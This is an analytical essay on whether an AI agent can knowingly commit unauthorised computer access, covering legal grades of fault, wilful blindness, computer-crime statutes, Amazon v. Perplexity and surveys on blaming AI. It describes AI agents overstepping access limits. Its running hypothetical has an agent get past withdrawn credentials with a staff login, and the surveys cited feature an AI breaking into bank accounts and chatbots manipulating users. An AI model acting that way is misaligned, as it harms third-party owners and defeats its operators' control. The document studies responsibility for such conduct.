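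List and Pettit also show, more surprisingly, that a group can hold a view most of its members reject. Suppose three runs each judge two claims, and each concludes that entry would lack permission only if it accepts both.

| | The machine belongs to an outsider | No permission covers the entry | So entry would lack the outsider's permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run 2 | Yes | No | No |
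| Run 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group votes on each of the two premises and reasons from the results, it concludes that entry would lack permission, although two of its three members disagree. If there were three premises and each of the three runs rejected a different one, the group would reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. A group's knowledge can therefore differ from that of most of its members.

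Such a group can count as the knower only if it has a way to form views and act on them. A shared message board might be enough if the runs read it and use it to decide what to do next. But if one run reads the letter without sharing its contents and another run enters the server, it would be wrong to combine the first run's knowledge with the second run's act and conclude that the group knowingly intruded.

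### What the two accounts allow

Functional accounts hold that belief and choice depend on what states do, not on how anything feels, so they leave all five elements of a knowing violation open to evidence. Sentience accounts differ in how much they rule out. Véliz requires feeling for moral agency, while a stricter theory could require it for belief itself, for instance by making feelings an essential part of Schwitzgebel's profile. The results for a system that feels nothing are as follows.

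| Element | Functional account | Feeling needed for moral agency | Feeling needed for belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real third party existed, and the agent believed so | Possible | Possible | The third party can exist, but the agent cannot believe so |
| Consent was missing | Depends on the owner | Depends on the owner | Depends on the owner |
| The agent was aware of this | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
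| The agent could have done otherwise | Possible, if it responds to reasons | Ruled out, if this means responding to moral reasons | Ruled out |
| The awareness bore on the act | Possible | Possible as a cause, ruled out as a moral reason | Ruled out |

An access log, transcript or repeated run could change a "ruled out" entry in the table only if it also showed that the system can feel.

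## How the law separates unauthorised access from knowing wrongdoing

For centuries, courts have had to decide what defendants knew without being able to observe their thoughts. They infer it from conduct and circumstances, such as a warning that arrived before the act, a lie told afterwards or a detour around a camera. Lawyers have therefore had to define states of mind precisely enough for juries to apply the definitions. Those definitions are useful for AI agents because investigators must also infer what an agent knew from outside evidence.

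These inferences rest on generalisations about people, which judges have sometimes relied on too heavily. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), a man drove off with a policeman clinging to his car, and the policeman fell and died. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the driver intended whatever a reasonable person would have expected to result. Parliament reversed this in 1967, and juries in England and Wales must now decide from all the evidence what the defendant himself intended or foresaw. Relying on such generalisations would be riskier with an AI agent. People who open a letter usually take in what it says, but an agent's transcript can contain a letter that had no effect on what the agent did next.

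### The grades of fault

Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that American criminal statutes used to describe a guilty mind with words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. In 1962 the American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practising lawyers, published the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures that replaced these words with four grades of fault. Many states adopted the grades, some almost word for word, as the New Hampshire General Court did in its *General Requirements of Culpability*.

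The grades apply separately to each element of an offence. An agent can enter a machine on purpose while being wrong about who owns it and whether the owner agreed. The following definitions apply the Code's grades to the missing permission alone.

| Grade | The entrant's state of mind about the missing permission |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Is aware that permission is missing, or believes or hopes that it is |
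| Knowledge | Is aware that permission is missing |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that permission is missing, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave |
| Negligence | Is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it, in a gross departure from reasonable care |

Purpose adds little here, because hardly any intruder wants the owner to object. The important distinction is between knowledge, where someone is aware that permission is missing, and recklessness, where they are aware only that it might be. Recklessness also requires the risk to be unjustifiable, and an emergency such as a fire can justify taking it.

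People are rarely certain of anything, so the Code counts a person as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. The Code does not specify how high the probability must be. Smolin and Wilder's method could be used to estimate an AI agent's degree of belief, but somebody would still have to choose the threshold.

The exception protects people who are sincerely mistaken. Suppose the publisher's agent has read that most machines at addresses like this one belong to outsiders, but believes that this machine belongs to the publisher. Under the Code, the agent does not know that it is entering a stranger's machine, even if its reasons for believing otherwise are weak.

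The high-probability rule is looser than the standard for a knowing violation, which requires awareness rather than strong suspicion. The looser rule is practical for a court because, without it, almost any defendant could claim slight doubt. The Code also does not generally require a defendant to know that the conduct is a crime. An agent would need to be aware of the facts that bring its conduct within a computer-crime statute, but it would not need to have heard of the statute.

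### Wilful blindness

Some people suspect the truth and take care not to confirm it. The leading American case on this is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). SEB held an American patent on a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one locally, where the fryers carried no American patent markings, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him it had copied SEB's. He found no infringement, and Pentalpha sold its fryers to American retailers.

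SEB had to show that Pentalpha knew it was causing others to infringe a patent. The Court held that wilful blindness was enough, provided the defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The traditional reason for the doctrine is that people who behave this way are as culpable as people who actually know. Pentalpha's silence towards its own lawyer was strong evidence against it.

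The lower court had required only that Pentalpha be deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test because wilful blindness has to go further than recklessness. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that courts should not substitute it for knowledge. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) pointed out that the ruling could affect every federal crime that requires knowledge.

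For an AI agent, the second requirement, avoidance, is harder to prove. An agent that never opens a site's terms because nothing in its task led it there has not avoided them. An agent that opens every letter in a folder except one titled "Withdrawal of customer access" looks more suspicious, although it might have skipped that letter because the title did not mention print files. Evidence that it would have opened the same letter under a neutral title would make avoidance much more likely.

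The *Model Penal Code* and *Global-Tech* also differ about an agent that thinks permission is very probably missing and enters the system without checking. Under the Code, the agent knows it lacks permission. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech*, it is not wilfully blind, because it took no steps to avoid finding out.

### Entering land and entering computers

A person who intentionally enters someone else's land commits the civil wrong of trespass, even if he sincerely and reasonably believes the land is his. In *Basely v Clarkson* (1681), a man mowing his own grass also cut some of his neighbour's because he was mistaken about the boundary. He was still liable, since he had meant to cut that grass.

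Trespass to land does require the entry to be the defendant's own act. In *Smith v Stone* (1647), other people had carried the defendant onto the land by force, and the court held that the trespass was theirs. By the same reasoning, Thomson's falling man would not be liable for trespass to land. In *Gilbert v Stone*, decided the same year, the defendant had entered because armed men threatened him, and the court held him liable because he had walked in himself. Trespass to land is close to an unauthorised crossing because the entrant's beliefs about permission do not affect liability, though they may affect what the owner can recover.

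Under the *Model Penal Code*, someone who enters a building commits criminal trespass only if he knows that he has no licence or privilege to do so. A person who enters land after a notice against trespass can be a "defiant trespasser", and a fence counts as notice if plainly designed to keep intruders out. The Code also gives a defence to anyone who reasonably believed that the owner would have let him in.

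#### The Computer Misuse Act

The basic offence in Britain's main computer-crime statute requires knowledge, so carelessness or recklessness is not enough. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person is guilty if he makes a computer perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, the access is unauthorised, and he knows at that time that it is unauthorised.

Under the Act, access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access of that kind and has no consent to it from anyone who is. The words "of that kind" matter when someone may use only part of a system. In a case the House of Lords decided in 1999, an American Express employee who was allowed to open certain customer accounts had opened others and passed on the details for use in fraud. The Lords held that permission to view some data did not make it lawful to view similar data elsewhere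 on the system.

Consent may also be implied, within limits. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails. His lawyers argued that a company that sets up a mail server consents to receiving mail. The court agreed that it consents to ordinary mail, but compared the company to a householder who lets visitors use the front path but does not invite burglars to use it. The court suggested that one way to find the limit was to imagine how the company would have answered if he had asked permission to send the emails.

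That question would help in the case of the printing firm. The firm's server may accept connections from anyone, but the publisher's agent can ask itself whether the firm would agree to a stranger copying files. If the agent is confident that the firm would refuse and enters the server anyway, it is close to having the knowledge that section 1 requires.

#### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorised access, and obtains information by doing so. It is less clear than the British Act about what the person must know. "Intentionally" might apply only to the access, as in trespass to land, or also to the lack of authorisation.

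The Supreme Court's ruling in *Ruan v. United States* (2022) supports the wider reading. The case concerned doctors prosecuted under a ban on knowingly or intentionally distributing certain drugs "except as authorized". The Court held that once a doctor produces evidence of being authorised, prosecutors must prove that he knew he was acting without authorisation, or intended to. It relied on the principle that the mental element should separate wrongful conduct from innocent conduct. That reasoning seems to apply equally well to computer access, though *Ruan* did not decide the point.

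In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money, which his department's rules forbade. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) summarises the holding, a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from areas of a computer that are off limits to him, not by using permitted information for an improper purpose. The sergeant was allowed to use the database, so he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Court described the test as whether the gates are "up or down", and left open whether a written policy can put an area off limits or only a technical barrier can.

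Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016) that authorisation depends on social norms about computers, much as physical trespass depends on a shared understanding of shops, gardens and locked doors. For the web, he drew the line at authentication, which is a check on who the visitor is, such as a password. On his view, getting round a password is trespass, but getting round a block on a particular network address is not, because the block only slows visitors down.

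Kerr's test is helpful for deciding whether a crime has occurred, but less helpful for deciding what an agent knew. An agent that reads terms excluding automated visitors and carries on may not trespass under the test, even though it knows the owner objects. An agent can also get past a password without knowing that it lacks permission, for example if the operator supplied the login and said it was valid.

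### Mistaken belief in consent

When someone wrongly believes that another person consents, the law can require only that the belief be honest, or also that it be reasonable. English law on rape moved from the first rule to the second. In *DPP v Morgan* (1975), three men claimed they believed a woman consented because her husband had told them so. The House of Lords held, by three to two, that a man who honestly believes a woman consents lacks the state of mind required for rape, however unreasonable his belief. It still upheld the convictions, because no properly directed jury would have accepted that the men believed she consented.

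The majority reasoned that the crime consists in intending to have intercourse without consent, or not caring whether there is consent, and that a man who believes there is consent has neither state of mind. Many people thought this gave victims too little protection, since a man could avoid conviction without trying to find out. Under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, a belief in consent now prevents a conviction for rape only if it is reasonable, and the jury must consider all the circumstances, including any steps the defendant took to find out whether the other person consented.

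English law still accepts some unreasonable beliefs about consent to property damage. Under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, a person has a defence if they honestly believed that the owner would have consented to the damage. In *Jaggard v Dickinson* (1981), a drunk woman broke into a stranger's house, mistaking it for the similar house of a friend who would not have minded. The court quashed her conviction because the Act required her belief to be honest but not justified.

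Both tests are useful for judging AI agents. *Morgan* helps determine whether a violation was knowing, since an agent that truly believed the printing firm's machine was the publisher's did not know it lacked permission. The 2003 Act helps determine whether the agent, or the people who designed it, should have done better. Its reference to steps taken is especially practical because an agent that can send a message can often ask for permission, and a transcript will usually show whether it did.

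### One intrusion with four beliefs

The table compares four versions of a run in which the publisher's agent enters the printing firm's server, treating the agent for now as if it were a person. It uses the same login, copies the same file and leaves after the same number of minutes in every version, so only its beliefs differ. The last three columns give the outcome under a rule like trespass to land, under an offence that requires knowledge, as section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act does, and under an offence that only a reasonable belief in permission can excuse.

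| What the agent believed | Grade of fault | Entry alone is enough | Knowledge required | Only a reasonable belief excuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It had read the firm's letter of refusal and understood it | Knowledge | Liable | Guilty | Guilty |
| It thought an unopened letter very probably contained a refusal, and left it closed so as not to find out | Wilful blindness, which counts as knowledge | Liable | Guilty | Guilty |
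| It thought that permission given nine years earlier might well have lapsed, and did not ask | Recklessness | Liable | Not guilty | Guilty |
| It took the machine for the publisher's own, because an inventory wrongly listed it | Negligence if it should have noticed the error, otherwise no fault | Liable | Not guilty | Guilty if the mistake was unreasonable |

The server's records would be the same in all four rows. They would be enough for the civil claim, but the criminal outcomes depend on what the agent had read, suspected and avoided. The third row is probably the hardest to classify, because an agent that writes "access may no longer be valid" could mean that permission may have lapsed or that the password may not work. Only the first meaning would show awareness of a risk to the owner's rights.

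### Whose knowledge counts when a program acts

In *Quoine v B2C2*, judges in Singapore had to decide what a program "knew". B2C2, a trading firm, used software to quote prices on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside market prices, and orders from other traders dwindled. B2C2's program then used a price that its programmer had set for an almost empty market, and sold ether for about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

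Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. But no human had taken part in the trades. The trial judge reasoned that the programs had no minds and did only what their programmers had written, so he considered what the person who wrote B2C2's software knew. In 2020 a majority of the Court of Appeal agreed, and considered the programmer's knowledge from the time he wrote the software until the trades. The programmer had not foreseen that the exchange would fail in this way, and had not set the price to exploit such a mistake, so B2C2 did not have the knowledge that Quoine alleged.

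Jonathan Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge who sat on the appeal, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought after learning about the trades. Such a trader would have realised immediately that something had gone badly wrong. This approach does not require anyone to have been thinking about the trades at the relevant time.

The majority's approach works poorly for the publisher's agent. B2C2's programmer had typed in the price himself, but nobody who trained the agent's language model had heard of the printing firm, let alone written a rule about it. Anyone looking for knowledge among the developer's staff would find none, even if the agent had read the letter of refusal a minute before it entered. The trial judge accepted that the law might have to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

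Companies raise a similar problem, because one employee may know a fact while another does the act. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to treat the combined knowledge of different employees as the bank's knowledge. Under English criminal law, the guilty mind has traditionally had to belong to someone senior enough to count as the company's directing mind. Adding up knowledge gives companies a reason to share information internally, but it is a poor guide to what several runs of an AI agent knew, because it can combine one run's knowledge with another's act.

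### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most prominent American case on AI agents and computer access began with a disagreement over whose permission counts. The AI company Perplexity offers a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before the release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025.

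On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, a federal trial judge in California, barred the assistant from Amazon's store while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). A central question, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), is whether the user's consent was enough or Amazon's terms prevailed. Kerr's theory suggests a different answer from Chesney's, since he held that someone who uses an account holder's password on her behalf generally shares her right of access.

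The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. At the appeal hearing, one judge asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to Stockopedia, a financial website. Another suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key that it then used to enter Amazon's computers.

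The court's decision of 4 August 2026 left the question of intent open. The statute applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Someone else must therefore have gained access. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the user's browser and send back instructions, but only the browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, and lifted the ban.

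ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court decided whose technology gained access, not whether Perplexity had authorisation. The conflict between the user's permission and Amazon's refusal therefore remains unresolved. In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit ruled for Facebook. Power Ventures had used Facebook members' accounts with their permission, and continued after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. The court compared the company to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box but arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can turn him away even though he has the friend's permission.

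The judges also applied the rule that ambiguous criminal statutes should favour the defendant, because Amazon's theory could have made ordinary users criminals. They said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, said that courts are still unsure who takes the legally significant actions online, and asked what the ruling meant for Perplexity's users.

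Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel of the court on 18 August (FindLaw, 2026), but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the trial court, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had dismissed parts of the suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead, without deciding whether Amazon will win them (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity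 Clear Dismissal Bid*).

None of these decisions concerns what the assistant knew. Perplexity certainly knew of Amazon's refusals, because Amazon sent them to the company, but the text available to the assistant in a given run might not have mentioned them. In a later dispute with Meta, Amazon blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, in September, and users who had sent Muse shopping began to see a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use", Constantin reports. If the text of such a notice reaches the agent, it has received the owner's refusal, and what it does next would be much better evidence of a knowing violation than anything Amazon wrote to Perplexity.

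The Ninth Circuit's reasoning also depends on a user's browser making the connection. Ropes & Gray expects that the result may differ when an agent contacts another company's servers directly. In the intrusions that developers disclosed in 2026, the agents were working in tests, and no customer had sent them to the affected companies. A court might therefore treat the developer as the one who gained access, but it would still have to find that the developer intended that access.

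### Proposals for attributing an AI system's conduct to people

Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a person who commits a crime through an actor who cannot be guilty is guilty of it himself. Someone who sends a small child to steal a purse, for example, is guilty of the theft. The doctrine applies easily to a person who tells an AI agent to break into a named company's systems, but it does not apply to a publisher that asked for a print file and never imagined that the AI agent would enter someone else's server to get it.

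*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raises the concern that AI systems may cause harm for which no person or company is liable. This could happen because the systems act with some autonomy and their workings are hard to explain. Liability is especially hard to establish for wrongs that require knowledge or intention when no human had the relevant state of mind. The paper makes no recommendations, but it raises legal personality for AI systems as a radical possibility for discussion.

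In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) propose avoiding the question of the system's state of mind. They would hold the people and companies that design and use AI systems to objective standards, such as reasonable care, or treat them as if they had intended the foreseeable results. This would help the printing firm, which mainly wants compensation and an end to the intrusions. The firm's claim would depend less on whether the system acted knowingly or by mistake, but the developer would still need to know which it was to prevent another entry.

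Britain has already reassigned responsibility in this way for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat of an approved car is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and the company responsible for the system answers to a regulator. Parliament could make this change without deciding whether a car can know facts such as the colour of a traffic light.

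Legal personality would not settle the question of knowledge either. A company becomes a legal person when it is registered, whether or not it has any beliefs. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day have the status of "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but in 2020 it took the position that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. No known legal system holds an AI system itself guilty. A court that calls an agent a tool has therefore decided who can be a defendant. An investigator can still use the grades of fault to ask whether the agent had read the letter, suspected what it contained or mistaken the machine for the publisher's own.

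## What surveys show about blaming machines

In a jury trial, ordinary people often decide what a defendant knew, using their everyday sense of "knowing". Psychologists study that sense with vignettes, short invented stories written in several versions. Each participant usually reads one version and rates the characters' knowledge, wrongdoing or blame. Because researchers assign the versions at random, they can attribute a difference between the groups' ratings to whatever they changed in the story.

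### A robot in a potato field

Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, told 347 Americans about Jarvis, a robot that manages the potato fields of a farming company. Jarvis is aware of a 20 per cent chance that a new fertiliser will pollute the local groundwater, and uses it anyway. People fall ill in only half of the stories.

The robot, Jarvis, had three versions. The simplest had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. The second also had concepts of pollution and human health, talked with people and formed hypotheses about what they were thinking. The most advanced could do all this and also had something like emotions, having learned "distress" from low batteries and overheated motors.

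Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that Jarvis knew it was putting people's health at risk, and how much blame it deserved. The story had told all of them that Jarvis was aware of the risk. Even so, they mostly denied that the simplest robot knew, though they agreed that the other two did. They also blamed the simplest robot much less. They may have reasoned that a robot with no idea of human health cannot know that it is putting anyone's health at risk.

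Kneer and Stuart conclude that people start to blame a machine once it can understand other minds. Their design can't isolate the effect of that ability, because the more capable robot could also talk and had concepts that the simpler one lacked. The result about emotions is easier to interpret, since only the most advanced robot had them and they made no clear difference to either rating. This suggests that people don't ordinarily require something to have feelings before they say it "knew", although participants may have doubted that a robot's "distress" was a feeling.

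### Whether people mean it literally

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, the same two researchers (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) gave 513 Americans a similar story in which Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that "can make its own decisions". The story stated whether Jarvis knew that the fertiliser pollutes groundwater.

Participants judged the action about equally wrong for all three agents, and much more wrong when Jarvis knew. When the story said that the agent knew, they agreed on average that it "knew", whether it was a robot, a human or a company. They also blamed the robot that knew, but less than they blamed the human or the company.

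People say that a car "wants" to change lanes without meaning that it has desires, and they might say that a robot "knew" something in the same way. To test this, Stuart and Kneer showed participants the story again and asked them to rate four statements: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. If "knew" were only a figure of speech, participants should have preferred the more cautious wordings for the robot but not for the human. Participants showed no clear sign of this, and Stuart and Kneer conclude that people mean the word literally.

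The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Anyone who knows something also has information about it, so participants could agree with all four statements without choosing between them. The version in quotation marks should also have seemed wrong for a human who really knew, but the wording made little difference for any of the agents, so many participants may have ignored the quotation marks. A better test would ask participants to choose between "it really knew" and "it only behaved as if it knew".

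A more basic limit is that the story had already stated, "Jarvis knows this." Participants could have rejected the word "knows," so their acceptance of it shows that it seemed natural to them. But they did not have to work out from evidence what the robot knew, as an investigator with a transcript must.

Suppose a thousand people read about the publisher's agent and nearly all agreed that it knew the printing firm had refused. Their answers would help predict what a jury might say and would be some evidence of what "knew" means in English. They would not show that the agent had opened the letter of refusal, or that the letter had any effect on what it did. Common usage also does not settle what a term applies to, since English speakers used to call whales fish.

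### An AI that breaks into a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) replaced the farm robot with a widely used AI assistant. In its basic story, a user asks the assistant to "generate money quickly", and the assistant decides by itself to break into hundreds of bank accounts. British and American participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the outcome.

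Carro and Lagnado then changed who set the aim and who chose the break-in, and in two versions they swapped the roles of the human and the AI. The table gives the average ratings from these two experiments, each with about 160 participants.

| What happens in the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human | Foresight of the AI | Foresight of the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human orders the break-in and the AI carries it out | 47 | 87 | 52 | 81 |
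| The human asks for money and the AI chooses the break-in | 74 | 50 | 69 | 42 |
| The AI sets its own aim and chooses the break-in | 73 | 49 | 69 | 41 |
| The AI orders the break-in and the human carries it out | 57 | 87 | 65 | 76 |
| The AI asks for money and the human chooses the break-in | 26 | 94 | 32 | 81 |

The willingness to blame machines that Kneer and Stuart found in 2021 therefore extends to current AI agents. Participants still blamed humans more, giving a blame rating of 94 to a human who chose the break-in and 74 to an AI that made the same choice. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous than a human, even when it does the same thing.

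The foresight ratings don't reliably reflect what the AI had been told. When the user orders the break-in, the AI has an explicit instruction naming the bank, so it has at least as much information about what will happen as an AI that thinks of the break-in itself. Yet participants rated its foresight at 52, compared with 69 for the AI that made its own decision. They seem to have credited more foresight to whichever party decided. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, this difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

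These versions vary what the user told the AI, but the bank never tells it anything. Readers will assume a bank objects to burglary, so their ratings can't show whether they distinguish an agent that ignored a refusal from one that never received it.

*Not All Authors Are Equal*, a series of experiments on plagiarism, varied whether the source had given permission to copy. Permission changed participants' moral judgements when the source was a human but not when it was ChatGPT. The AI was the source of the copied work, not the wrongdoer, but the result shows that a vignette can detect the effect of consent on moral judgements.

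A similar experiment on intrusions could vary separately whether the printing firm had refused and whether the agent had read the refusal letter. Readers who said "it knew" only when the agent had read the letter would be judging the agent's awareness, while readers who said so whenever the firm had refused would be confusing the firm's refusal with the agent's knowledge of it. Carro and Lagnado propose another useful variation, in which the AI knows it is being tested. Readers might judge the AI differently if it believed the bank was part of the test.

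### Accidents with several people to blame

People blame AI systems less readily for accidents when they can also blame others. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI, including one in which an AI system deleted a business's data and one in which a manuscript leaked. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Only 36 per cent of the participants assigned the AI any fault in either accident they judged.

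Stuart and Kneer asked participants to rate only Jarvis. *The Double Standard of Ownership* warns that people who see harm look for someone to blame, and may blame the only candidate they are offered. Participants may therefore have blamed the farm robot partly because they had no one else to blame. That can't explain everything, because Carro and Lagnado's participants could also blame the user and still gave the AI 74 out of 100. But the AI in that study had chosen to commit a crime, and participants rated each party on a separate scale, so blaming one did not leave less blame for another.

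### Whether fluent systems mislead people

Until recently, almost anything that could hold a conversation was a person. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people therefore assume there is a mind behind fluent language, even when a language model produces it. A 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), offers some support. Most of its representative American sample attributed at least some conscious experience to ChatGPT. More frequent users attributed more, although they may have used ChatGPT more because they already saw it as more conscious.

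Thinking that a system has experiences is different from thinking it knows things. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, people generally see language models as having a moderate capacity to act and plan but very little capacity to feel. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked their jurors about the AI systems they used in daily life, and two-thirds rated the systems' pain and pleasure both at zero. This is compatible with Colombatto and Fleming's result, because people can attribute some kind of experience to ChatGPT without thinking it suffers.

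Blame also depended little on whether jurors attributed a mind to AI. Jurors who thought their own AI systems could plan or feel assigned hardly any more fault to the AI in the stories. The correlations were 0.12 for planning and 0.11 for feeling, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and neither was clearly different from zero. In the farm experiment, by contrast, blame rose with the robot's described abilities. The link may have been so weak among the jurors because they rated different systems from the ones they judged.

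To say that people over-attribute minds, a researcher needs to know how much mind is there. If functional accounts of belief are right, someone who says that a capable agent "knew" a password was missing may be correct, while the claim that ChatGPT enjoys conversation has much less support. The surveys can't establish which of these claims is mistaken. They also leave open how much of the effect comes from fluency, since Kneer and Stuart's talking robots also understood more. A direct test would compare two agents with identical information and actions, one writing in clipped notes and the other in friendly prose.

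### Whether blaming the system protects its developer

In an opinion article about the attack on Hugging Face, *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that calling the agents "rogue" obscures how such systems work and could help the company build its defence. This worry rests on the assumption that blaming a machine reduces the blame placed on the people behind it.

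Kneer and Stuart thought they had found such a shift, because participants blamed the farming company less when it used a more capable robot. The difference was small, however, and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). A simpler explanation is that the company may have deserved more blame when it used the less capable robot, because leaving the fields to a robot that has no concept of pollution is a worse decision than leaving them to one that does.

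Carro and Lagnado provide better evidence on developers. In one version of their story, the developer's own tests showed that the AI could attack banks, and the developer released it anyway. In another, the developer skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer's blame at about 80 out of 100 in both, even though they rated the AI's at 68 in the version where it chose the break-in. Adding the developer to the story hardly changed the ratings of the AI, but participants blamed the user less. These developers had obviously behaved badly, though, and people may be more forgiving of one that tested carefully and missed something.

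Dramatic descriptions of the AI made little difference either. In the version where the AI set its own aim, Carro and Lagnado described it as seeking power, yet it received almost the same blame as an AI that was only trying to fill the user's request. The user's blame was also almost the same in both versions. The experiment included no developer, so it only partly tests the worry about "rogue" agents.

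People can also blame a company and its system together. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), participants considered scenarios in which chatbots manipulated their users, and some held both the model and the company responsible. In a scenario about hidden reasoning, 13 held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user.

The evidence that users escape blame is stronger. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, participants read about a legal decision in which an AI played a small, moderate or large part. As the AI's part grew, their ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, while their ratings of the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. Some of that fall may be fair, because the human also had less authority over the decision.

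Nguyen, Xu and colleagues told their jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. One juror had first given 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. If the company had taken over the AI's whole share, it would have had 55 per cent. If everyone's share had grown in proportion, the victim would have had about 12 per cent, the company 47 and the user 41. Instead, the juror gave the victim 25 per cent, the user 45 and the company 30, which was 10 points less than the company had when the AI was included.

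Of the 97 judgements that had given the AI some fault, 71 passed at least part of its share to the victim or the user. That count treats any part of the share that the company did not take over as misplaced, which makes sense only if a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee. By the more cautious standard of proportional shares, the victim or the user still received extra fault in 26 of 95 judgements. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues suggest changing the law to protect victims, so that a company that carelessly deployed or used an AI system could have to pay all the compensation due, even if others were also at fault.

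## What access logs show, and what else investigators need

A company that suspects an intruder usually checks its access log first. Each time a server receives a request, it adds a line to the log, typically with the time, the account, the request and the result. Suppose the printing firm's log has these four lines from the afternoon when the publisher's agent copied the print file.

| Time | Account | Request | Result |
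|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | None | Customer files | Refused: login required |
| 14:02:19 | The publisher's old login | Customer files | Refused: login withdrawn |
| 14:09:40 | A staff member's login | Customer files | Accepted |
| 14:10:05 | The same staff login | Final print file | File sent |

With these lines, the firm can prove that a visitor met a barrier twice and then passed it with someone else's login. If the staff member confirms that she lent her login to nobody, and nobody else at the firm had agreed to the visit, then the visitor had no permission. The firm is also a real third party. Together, these facts establish one and a half of the five elements of a knowing violation. The lack of permission is one full element, but the firm being real is only half of the first element, which also requires the agent to have believed that the firm was real.

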